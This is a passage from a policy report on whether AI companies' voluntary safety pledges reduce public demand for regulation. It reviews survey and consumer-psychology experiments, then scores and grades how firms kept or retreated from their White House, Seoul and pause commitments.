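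The questions also referred to "technology firms" and "technology companies" in general, so respondents may have been thinking of a phone maker or a social network. An AI company with a good record could do better than the average technology firm, and a notorious one could do worse. Because respondents judged proposals for the future, the experiment can't show how opinion changes once companies have acted.

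### Whether company action weakens the demand for law

A company's own rules may benefit it politically if they make people feel that a law is no longer urgent, even if people don't prefer those rules to a law. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, made this argument in an article for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). By going further than the law requires, companies may persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. He gives the possible example of stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply and may help the industry avoid a tax.

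*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that can regulate itself in response to activist boycotts. If there is no public regulator, the company would be better off if it couldn't regulate itself, because activists keep up costly boycotts in the hope of forcing it to. If there is a regulator, the opposite is true. The company regulates itself to prevent public regulation, and activists boycott it to make public regulation more likely. In this model, a company's voluntary rules may be a response to the threat of a law, so they are weak evidence of what it would do without that threat.

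Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can preempt government regulation by adopting voluntary environmental programs. Their experiments measured how such programs affected support for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. The studies covered six environmental issues, and the regulations included a complete ban on neonicotinoids, a class of crop insecticides.

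Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. This is more surprising among activists and officials than among voters. Most voters know little about insecticides, so they might be easily reassured, but activists and officials have more reason to know that a modest program may achieve much less than a ban.

The effects were strongest when every company in the industry took part. This limits the strategy, because one company that refuses to join can undermine it for the rest, and each company would prefer the others to bear the cost. For AI, this suggests that a joint commitment like the one in Seoul or the 2026 White House accord would weaken the demand for legislation more than a safety framework that one company publishes alone.

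A Swiss study found that companies' voluntary initiatives can also reduce public pressure to regulate what they do abroad. Governments usually regulate what companies do inside their own borders, so a Swiss company operating abroad answers mainly to the host country. International bodies have published codes of conduct for such companies, but the codes aren't binding. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) drew on a national referendum in Switzerland, which makes its evidence more realistic than most because citizens had a say in an actual decision about the law.

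The Swiss case also resembles AI in that people in Zurich can't easily see how a mining company treats a village abroad, just as ChatGPT users can't see how OpenAI tested the model. In both cases, a voluntary initiative may reassure people mainly because they can't find out whether it is working.

### Results that point the other way

Voluntary action by companies does not always reduce support for government regulation. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the research as contradictory. It cites a finding that action by a whole industry can reduce support for strict regulation, but also a study in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for government regulation.

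The number of companies that acted may explain the difference. If a whole industry acts, people may conclude that the problem is solved. If one company acts, it shows that the improvement is affordable and makes its competitors look careless, which is an argument for requiring them to do the same. This is only one possible reading, because the studies differed in other ways too. But if it is right, an AI company that wanted a law could help bring one about by setting an example and pointing out that others hadn't followed.

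The quality of the commitment also matters. *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms*, published by NRP 73, a Swiss research program on the sustainable economy, reports a survey of 6,726 people in Germany and the United States. The better a company's environmental record and the more ambitious its commitment, the more willing people were to support a favorable political environment for it. But the researchers told respondents how the company had behaved. Most Americans can't recognize the name of Anthropic's CEO, and they know too little to compare the company's safety record with OpenAI's.

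If companies get political credit for weak promises, critics might be able to take that credit away by exposing the promises as weak. Kolcava tested this in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* by telling people that critics had denounced a company's shallow environmental measures as greenwashing, an attempt to make the company look greener than it was. The accusation changed people's attitudes but only modestly changed their preferences about regulation. Kolcava concluded that short-run shifts in public support for regulation are unlikely to keep companies in check.

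This result suggests that a broken promise may not automatically lead people to demand a law, since they can think worse of a company without changing their minds about policy. However, the experiment tested weak measures rather than broken promises, which might well provoke more anger.

### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether voluntary commitments by AI companies reduce public support for AI regulation. The evidence comes from environmental policy and companies' conduct abroad, and the effect could plausibly be weaker or stronger for AI.

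The effect could be weaker because the public is so suspicious of AI companies. Few people in Verasight's poll thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to protect the public, and people who see a pledge the same way may not be reassured by it. Many people will also never hear about the pledge. In the days after the White House accord, most Americans had heard little or nothing about the event where the companies signed it.

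It could be stronger because AI safety is hard to judge. A voter knows what an insecticide ban means and can see that a small reduction in use falls short of it. She has no similar way to tell whether a company's testing program is thorough or trivial. She may also have no particular law in mind that the pledge would replace.

Displacement could happen even if the public never hears of a pledge, because officials respond to voluntary programs too. A legislator who believes that the leading companies have agreed to outside audits may move on to another issue. An experiment on AI should therefore include officials or their staff as well as voters. Researchers could show some participants the commitments that companies have signed, vary whether one company or all of them had joined and whether there was a penalty, and then ask all participants whether they supported required testing.

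### Preferring public rules and relaxing anyway

The two kinds of experiment show that people in several countries prefer the government to write the rules, but that company action can reduce the demand for government rules. Both findings could be true of the same person, as a numerical example shows.

Suppose a voter believes that a law would remove 60% of the danger from AI and that company rules would remove 40%. If a survey offers her both as proposals, she chooses the law. But she also thinks a law is worth the trouble of passing and running only if it removes at least another 30% of the danger. While the companies are doing nothing, the law would remove 60%, so she supports it. Once they have adopted their own rules, the law would remove only an extra 20%, so she stops asking for it, even though she still thinks the government would do a better job.

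Her reasoning is sound if she is right about the companies. But suppose they keep only part of their promise, and their rules remove just 10% of the danger. The law would then remove an extra 50%, and she would have given up on it by mistake. This is the harm of trusting a company more than it deserves, and she can suffer it without trusting the company very much, as long as she thinks its rules are good enough for now.

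With the same numbers, a weak pledge leaves everyone worse off if it reduces the law's chance of passing from 50% to below 40%. Without the pledge, a 50% chance of the law passing removes 30% of the danger on average. The weak pledge removes 10% on its own, and the law would add another 50 percentage points, so a 40% chance of passing also gives an average of 30%. If the companies kept their promise in full, their rules would remove 40% of the danger on their own, and the public would be safer than without the pledge even if the law never passed.

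Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that displacement might be beneficial under some conditions, since self-regulation can save some of the costs of making and applying public rules. They add that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort. A voter deciding whether to keep pressing for a law would need to know how genuine that effort is, and the companies' announcements are poor evidence of it.

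## Experiments on sincerity and outside checks

Most voters can't see how hard an AI company is trying to keep its promises, so they guess its motives from what it says and does. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments on how people make such guesses. The companies in these experiments tend to sell cigarettes or oil, and they give to good causes rather than promise to test their products. But an experimenter can change one detail of a company's story and keep the rest the same, so experiments can show what makes people suspicious, which polls on motives can't.

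### How people infer a motive

People tend to assume that someone they know little about is a good person if she does a good thing. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, describe two limits on this tendency. Good behavior is weaker evidence of character than bad behavior, because social pressure encourages it. And once people suspect an ulterior motive, they start to consider other explanations for what they have seen.

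Both limits apply to an AI safety pledge. Refusing to sign one at the White House might be embarrassing, and a company that signs may want good publicity or a friendly government.

### A cigarette maker that gives to charity

Yoon and colleagues studied when good deeds improve the image of a company with a bad reputation. In their first experiment, 128 undergraduates read about an invented Belgian cigarette maker. One group read only a short description of the company. The others also read that it was a large donor, either to cancer research, which is obviously connected to its products, or to environmental protection, which isn't. Some of these students learned about the donations from the company's advertising and others from an independent nonprofit that evaluates companies' behavior. All the students then rated the company from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how good and how likable it was.

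The second experiment, with 124 undergraduates, used a real oil company, Exxon. Students read that Exxon had the worst environmental record in its industry, and the researchers later told them this was incorrect. This time the environment was the related cause and cancer research the unrelated one, and a newspaper article replaced the nonprofit.

| What students learned about donations | Rating of the cigarette maker | Rating of Exxon |
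|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, from the company's advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from the company's advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

When either company advertised its support for the related cause, students thought worse of it than if they had heard nothing about the donation. When they heard the same news from an independent source, the company's image neither suffered nor improved. Its image improved only when an independent source reported donations to the unrelated cause.

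Students in every group assumed that the company wanted to improve its image, and rated this motive at about 6.6 out of 7. The groups differed in how much they thought it also cared about the cause. In the first experiment, students who had seen the advertising rated its sincere concern at 2.2 on average, compared with 3.3 among those who had heard from the nonprofit. A company therefore doesn't need people to think it is selfless, so the polls on AI companies' motives seem a little less damning.

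Perceived sincerity probably explains only part of the difference between the sources. When Yoon and colleagues controlled for it, the independent source's advantage shrank from 1.01 to 0.64 points in the first experiment and from 1.35 to 0.66 in the second. Even that partial role is uncertain, because students rated the company before they answered questions about its motives, and a student who had just given a low rating might have blamed bad motives to justify it. The groups were also small, at about 25 students each.

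### What the money went on

In the third experiment, 139 undergraduates read about the same cigarette maker or about an invented, well-regarded maker of nicotine patches. Some learned nothing about donations. The rest learned from the company's advertising that it supported cancer research, the combination that had hurt the cigarette maker before. Some of these students read that the company had given $18.3 million to cancer organizations and spent $2.1 million advertising its support. The others read that it had given $2.1 million and spent $18.3 million on the advertising.

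Students who knew nothing about the donations rated the cigarette maker 3.27. Its rating was 4.17 when it gave more than it spent on advertising and 1.63 when it spent more on advertising than it gave. The patch maker's rating rose from 5.65 to 6.30 in the first case and fell to 4.21 in the second, even though it had a good reputation and had given $2.1 million.

Both versions of each company spent $20.4 million in total, so the students were responding to what the money bought, not just the amount, as the theory of costly signals would predict. An AI company might therefore gain more from showing that it spends heavily on testing than from publicizing its commitment to test.

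This has two problems. First, Yoon and colleagues point out that many people may not know about a company's good works if it hardly advertises them. Second, the students took the figures as given. An AI company can count a lot of ordinary engineering as safety work, so its figures wouldn't mean much until an outsider had checked them.

### What this predicts for a distrusted company's pledge

An AI safety pledge concerns harm that the company's own products might do, so it resembles the cigarette maker's support for cancer research more than its support for the environment. If the results carried over directly, a distrusted AI company that advertised its pledge would lose public favor, and one whose pledge the public learned of through the news would gain nothing.

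But a donation doesn't change the company's main business. Yoon and colleagues expected students to reason that a cigarette maker that really cared about cancer would change its business practices. An AI company that pledges to test models before release, or to hold back a dangerous one, is promising such a change. People who believe the pledge have less reason to find it hypocritical than a donation from a company that keeps its practices the same.

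This is a good reason to expect a weaker backfire from safety pledges, although it depends on the public noticing the difference. A specific promise that would visibly delay a product should benefit more than a general statement about responsibility. Critics and consumers attacked the tobacco company Philip Morris when it began supporting a campaign to stop young people from smoking, even though the campaign might have seemed to go against the company's own interests.

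Lee, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *A Study on the Interaction between Corporate Reputation and Negativity Framing*, also found that companies with poorer reputations could improve how people judged their good works by choosing causes further from their business, or by giving people information that brought more positive thoughts to mind. An AI company could do both by paying for flood relief and publicizing medical discoveries made with its models. This might improve its image but would not make its models safer.

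In some experiments, good works made companies with bad reputations more credible, perhaps because people had expected so little of them, but did nothing for the credibility of admired companies. A pledge from a distrusted AI company therefore may not backfire. A safer prediction is that its effect will depend more on how people hear about it and what the company visibly gives up than on its wording.

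### Why people dislike hypocrites

People may suspect a company's motives when it makes a promise, but they may also learn later that it didn't keep it. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. A cheater who condemns cheating leads others to think that she doesn't cheat, which gives her a better reputation than she deserves.

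The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies in which they tested this. In the first, 619 people read online about characters such as a student who might cheat on a chemistry exam and a runner who might take performance-enhancing drugs. A character who condemned the bad behavior made a better impression than one who didn't, but only if participants had no information about how she actually behaved.

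The second study found that condemning the behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that she didn't do it. But in the third study, people thought less of a character who condemned downloading music illegally and did it anyway than of one who falsely denied doing it.

The best evidence for the theory comes from studies of "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behavior but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Their words and deeds conflict as much as an ordinary hypocrite's, but they don't mislead anyone. In the fourth study, participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, hypocrites who admitted to a different, equally serious fault weren't judged as leniently. So people seemed to object to the deception rather than the inconsistency.

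An AI company that calls its competitors careless is like the character who condemns cheating. If people judge companies the way they judge individuals, this company will seem more careful than one that only describes its own tests, and people will judge it more harshly if it turns out to have skipped its tests. A company that admits it will release models as fast as its competitors do gets no credit for restraint, but it also won't be punished for creating a false impression. A company that skipped its safety tests probably won't get much forgiveness by apologizing for a privacy lapse.

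The characters in these studies were individuals, however, and people already expect companies to look after their own interests. Someone who never believed an AI company's pledge is not deceived when the company breaks it. If people punish hypocrisy because it deceives them, public distrust should partly protect AI companies from that punishment. Consistent with this, some consumer experiments found that information contradicting a company's claims hurt admired companies more than disreputable ones. A distrusted company would then have less reason to keep its word.

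### Pledging and then retreating

A company can abandon a promise secretly, or it can announce the decision and explain why. The research on hypocrites clearly predicts that the public will judge a secret retreat more harshly if it comes out. It is less clear how people will judge an open one, because the honest hypocrites in that research admitted their fault at the time and misled nobody. A company that drops a promise after three years has already had three years of credit for it, and the promise may also have discouraged lawmakers from passing a law.

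However, a promise about the future can be sincere and still become hard to keep. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, presents a framework in which companies can come to seem hypocritical through deceptive practices or through behavior that is merely inconsistent. An open retreat from a promise counts as inconsistent behavior unless people conclude that the company never meant to keep the promise. The Seoul commitments let companies change their thresholds if they publish reasons. Companies that use this provision to retreat are in effect asking the public to treat the change as honest inconsistency.

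In experiments where outside reports contradicted a company's claims, people found a company that had failed to make progress (inconsistency) about as hypocritical as one that had lobbied against its own stated goals (deception). The order of events may matter more. People seem to find a company more hypocritical if it announces a standard and then violates it than if it misbehaves first and announces the standard afterwards. AI companies that make a pledge and then retreat from it are in the first group.

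A company could avoid the problem by promising less, such as by saying it will hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor releases a similar one. But an article on honesty research from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that admitting to moral nuance can count against people even more than hypocrisy does. If the same is true of companies, they have a reason to make absolute promises that they may not keep.

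Suppose an absolute pledge raises a company's public approval by 10 points and a hedged one raises it by only 2, but approval falls by 30 points if the public learns that the company has broken the absolute pledge. The company thinks it has a 50% chance of breaking that pledge and that, if it does, the public has a 20% chance of finding out. Its expected loss is 3 points (10% of 30), so the absolute pledge still gains it 7 points on average, and it makes a promise it may well not keep. If outside checks raise the chance of discovery to 80%, the expected loss rises to 12 points, and the company does better with the hedged pledge.

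With these numbers, outside checks would lead companies to make more modest promises even before an auditor caught anyone. The public might see this as a step backward and trust the companies less, even though the new promises would be more reliable.

### What an outside source adds

The experiments by Yoon and colleagues compared a company's own account of its donations with an independent source's, but did not test an audit. Students found the information fairly believable from either source, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 in the first experiment. The independent source made the company look less as if it was showing off, but it didn't convince students that the donations were real, because they largely accepted that already.

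An auditor's main job is to establish facts. People may doubt that an AI company ran the tests it promised, or that the tests were any good, and an auditor could settle those doubts. Doubts of this kind hardly arose about the donations in the experiments, so the experiments may understate how much an audit could help.

They may overstate it in another respect, since Yoon and colleagues presented the outside source as unbiased. The company had apparently not hired the nonprofit or the newspaper, and nothing suggested that either might be lenient. Brundage and colleagues write that when AI developers give outside assessors access to non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Someone who knew this might treat such an assessment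 as another kind of company advertising.

Who announces an audit's result could matter for the same reason. If a company centers its publicity on a favorable audit, people hear about an independent finding from an interested party. Yoon and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their results suggest that the finding would help the company's image more if the auditor published it and the company said little.

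Their results are less informative about which outsiders people believe. Donations to the unrelated cause improved ratings by 1.1 points when the nonprofit reported them and by 1.9 when the newspaper did. But the newspaper experiment also used a different company, industry and cause, so any of these could explain the gap. Donations to related causes didn't clearly improve ratings, whichever source reported them.

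More disclosure by the companies themselves would not be a good substitute for an outside check either. Brundage and colleagues note that many safety details need an expert to interpret them, and judging by the experiments, people may treat whatever a company discloses about its good works as self-promotion.

### Whether checks help most where trust is lowest

When people doubt the auditor, an outside check can raise trusting people's confidence more than distrustful people's, even though trusting people were already willing to take the company's word. In the earlier worked example, passing an audit that both observers trusted raised the distrusting observer's confidence by 33 percentage points and the trusting observer's by 27. When both thought there was a 50% chance that the auditor was lax, the distrusting observer gained 9 points and the trusting observer gained 11.

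Someone who distrusts AI companies may also be more likely to distrust their auditors. If only the distrusting observer doubts the auditor, she gains 9 points while the trusting observer gains 27. The audit then widens the gap between them and has less effect on the observer who most needed convincing.

None of the experiments described here tested this. The nearest comparison is in the third experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which included a cigarette maker with a bad reputation and a patch maker with a good one. Which company gained more from evidence of generous giving depends on how one measures improvement. The cigarette maker's rating rose by 0.90 points and the patch maker's by 0.65, but the patch maker started near the top of the scale. Its gain covered about 48% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with about 24% for the cigarette maker.

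The comparison also concerns spending rather than an audit, and the students had no particular reason to doubt the spending. It varies the company's reputation, but the question for AI is whether people with different levels of trust respond differently to the same company.

### From consumers to citizens

The students in these experiments judged whether they liked a company. A citizen thinking about AI safety has to judge whether a company will do what it promised, and whether a law is needed in case it doesn't. One of these judgments can change more than another. Kolcava found that accusations of greenwashing changed people's attitudes more than their preferences about regulation. An audit might similarly improve an AI company's image without reducing support for a law, or reassure people about one promise while they still dislike the company.

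The stakes also differ, because a smoker who dislikes a cigarette maker can buy another brand, but a chatbot user who switches is still exposed to a dangerous model that someone else uses. She may therefore want stronger evidence before she stops worrying. Or she may pay less attention than a shopper would, because her opinion has so little effect on what the company does.

Biały and colleagues' review of research on attitudes to AI gives another reason for caution: people's trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in an AI system. For example, a patient may accept an AI diagnosis as much because she trusts the health service as because she thinks the system is accurate. Safety audits of frontier models aren't backed by a similarly familiar institution, so a study of AI in hospitals might overestimate how much an auditor's approval would reassure people. The review also found that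 the empirical studies hardly covered artificial general intelligence, the subject of some of the companies' most serious promises.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI companies is that people discount a company's good deed when the company itself praises it. This effect appeared with two companies and two kinds of outside source, and it requires no knowledge of the technology. Its size is much less likely to carry over, because Yoon and colleagues deliberately used strong contrasts and acknowledge that real cases are often less clear-cut. Their students also read the whole story, while few people will read an AI company's pledge in full.

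A better test for AI would start by measuring how much people trust the companies, preferably some weeks before the experiment so that they don't adjust their later answers to match. Researchers would then show everyone the same safety promise. Some people, chosen at random, would see only the promise, while the rest would also learn that an auditor had found the company in compliance. The auditor could be one that the company had chosen and paid, one that the government had appointed, or one that had publicly reported other companies' failures to comply. Participants would estimate the chance that the company will keep its promise and say whether they still want a law. If the auditor that had reported failures persuaded the least trusting people and the company's own choice didn't, the main doubt to address would be about the auditor rather than the company.

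## What AI companies have done with their promises

Participants in the experiments learned from the researchers how a company had behaved. With AI companies, somebody has to find that out, and outsiders can see only part of what the companies do. To find out, researchers and campaigners have scored companies on the White House commitments, counted how many met the Seoul deadline and graded companies twice a year. These assessments mostly measure what companies publish, which is only a rough guide to whether they keep their promises.

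### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on the 30 indicators drawn from the eight White House promises. They used only evidence that each company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

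The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages for each promise varied even more than most of the company scores:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
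| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first also scored higher than the eight that signed two months later (69% against 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company would have done without promising anything, and there is no way to tell from the scores how much.

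### How one promise was scored

The companies promised to protect their model weights by keeping them in a suitably secure environment, running a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff whose jobs required it. Each of these became an indicator. Companies earned no points for general good practice in computer security or for limiting access to data or code, because the promise was about weights.

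Anthropic earned the first point by describing specific protections for its weights, such as requiring two people to approve an action. It earned the second because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk program. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not say that they restricted access to the weights. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

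OpenAI and Microsoft also scored two, but did not earn the point for insider threats. Google and Amazon scored one each. That makes 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%, the figure Wang and colleagues give in their summary. In their detailed results, they give 23% because they award Palantir all three points, reasoning that it doesn't develop frontier models and so has no such weights to protect. Model-weight security ranks last whichever figure is used.

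The companies have their own reasons to guard their weights, so they probably protect them better than their documents show.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Salesforce, for example, got no point for internal red-teaming despite conducting 19 exercises, because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks, and national security. They may have covered all three. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof of what they did.

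Some zeros also depend on a strict reading of vague promises. All 16 companies scored zero for helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit for it because the fund's description mentioned only understanding of AI's capabilities.

A point from Wang and colleagues doesn't prove that a company kept its promise, because they gave credit for helpful steps even when the company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

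Companies also got full marks for watermarking if they made no audio or image models. Nvidia got four of its 15 points this way. Excluding such points would lower Nvidia's score from 50% to 42% (11 out of 26), but Anthropic's only from 80% to 77%.

The two scorers agreed on 76% of the combinations before discussing them, which Wang and colleagues call substantial, although two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. A difference of a few points between companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too big to be a matter of interpretation.

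Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report regularly on how they have met each promise, and they praise Anthropic for a web page that does roughly this. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how open AI developers are, found that companies engaged less with it in 2025 than in 2024. Six companies, including Anthropic, had not supplied a report, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

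### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit is much easier to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as February 10, 2025. A company that had published nothing by then missed the deadline, whatever it was doing in private.

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the documents. At around the time of the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 of the 20 companies:

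- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI (a draft).
- **Published something less:** IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published nothing:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This count and METR's can both be right, because METR recorded only whether a document existed. The promise also required the document to set out the company's risk thresholds and how it would stay below them, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the terms, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance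 of frontier AI*. METR would therefore count a framework that is vague about its thresholds, but the Midas Project would not.

More than a year later, in the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no framework from two of the companies that had published nothing, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). These are among the clearest broken promises in the record, and outsiders can identify them only because the companies promised to publish something by a set date.

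### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework in time, but in 2025 critics accused it of breaking another part of the Seoul agreement. In March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a report on its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and it had already run the tests. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short document with little about safety, and a fuller account followed in late April, according to a TIME report from that August.

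In an August open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It told TIME that the testers included the UK government's AI Security Institute, but that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The dispute is hard to settle because the signatories promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments but did not say how soon after a release a report was due. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports for significant new public releases, again without a deadline. On a literal reading, then, Google missed no deadline. But people already using the model could fairly say that a safety report is most useful before they start. If companies can avoid the question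 of timing by calling a release experimental, the promise protects very few people.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. This edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas that expert knew about. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

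| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The scores in brackets use the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4. "Existential safety" means a company's preparation for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

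These grades measure safety practices, and a company can have poor practices without breaking a promise. DeepSeek isn't on METR's list of Seoul signatories, so it broke no promise made there by not having a framework, yet it gets the same F for frameworks as Mistral, which did sign. Anthropic has the best grade for its framework, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers thought what remained was still the most detailed framework in the industry.

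The index compares companies' words with their conduct most directly on whistleblowing. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They marked Meta down most, because it had enforced an agreement not to criticize the company. The reviewers also noted a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Given that finding, the point Wang and colleagues gave Meta for protecting children seems generous.

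The index has the same basic weakness as the earlier study, because the institute could not verify the companies' official reports and had to assume they were true. But the institute also used journalism and court cases, so companies had less control over their grades.

### An advocate as examiner

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner. When it published an earlier edition in 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, said the results showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding standards were the only solution, according to the institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern.

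This affects the choice of indicators as well as the grades. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company could be quite open about its models and still reject that statement.

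Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can scrutinize its models independently. This objection is reasonable for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

The grades are therefore best read as the opinion of a well-informed panel that thinks the danger is great. A panel less worried about superintelligence would probably have given fewer Fs. But the panel's claims about weakened commitments depend much less on its outlook, because anyone can check them by comparing an old safety policy with a new one.

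The institute says it wants the index to create reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards, which makes it a small attempt at enforcement. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and he took the five survey responses as a sign that they cared. However, a company that expects a bad grade may stop cooperating. xAI declined to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and it had also fallen from fourth place to seventh.

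### Promises to stop

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also regressed.

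A pledge with an exception for when competitors are less careful is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds. The Freshfields summary mentions no such exception. However, the agreement allows a company to loosen its thresholds, which could have much the same effect.

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. In 2023 it had promised not to continue developing more capable models without adequate safeguards. The third version of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor and Transformer reported at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

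This argument has some force. A pause by one company reduces the total danger only if its competitors don't quickly build the same thing, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much. Anthropic also announced the change instead of waiting to break the old pledge. Its policy now includes regular reports on risk, with some outside review, so outsiders may learn more about the company than before.

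Only one company at a time can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted this condition, it would bind at most one of them, and it would bind none in a close race, when a pledge to stop matters most. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, when several companies were already racing to release chatbots. Anthropic had credit for an unconditional promise for more than two years, and it withdrew the promise as keeping it became more likely to be expensive.

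By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, both would slow or pause only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

The institute reports that all four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. The companies had set these bans themselves and were free to change them, so people who chose a product because of the ban had no guarantee that it would last.

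### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said that over the next four years, this work would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Because the promise included a number, it looked unusually easy to check.

The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it closed the team because it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

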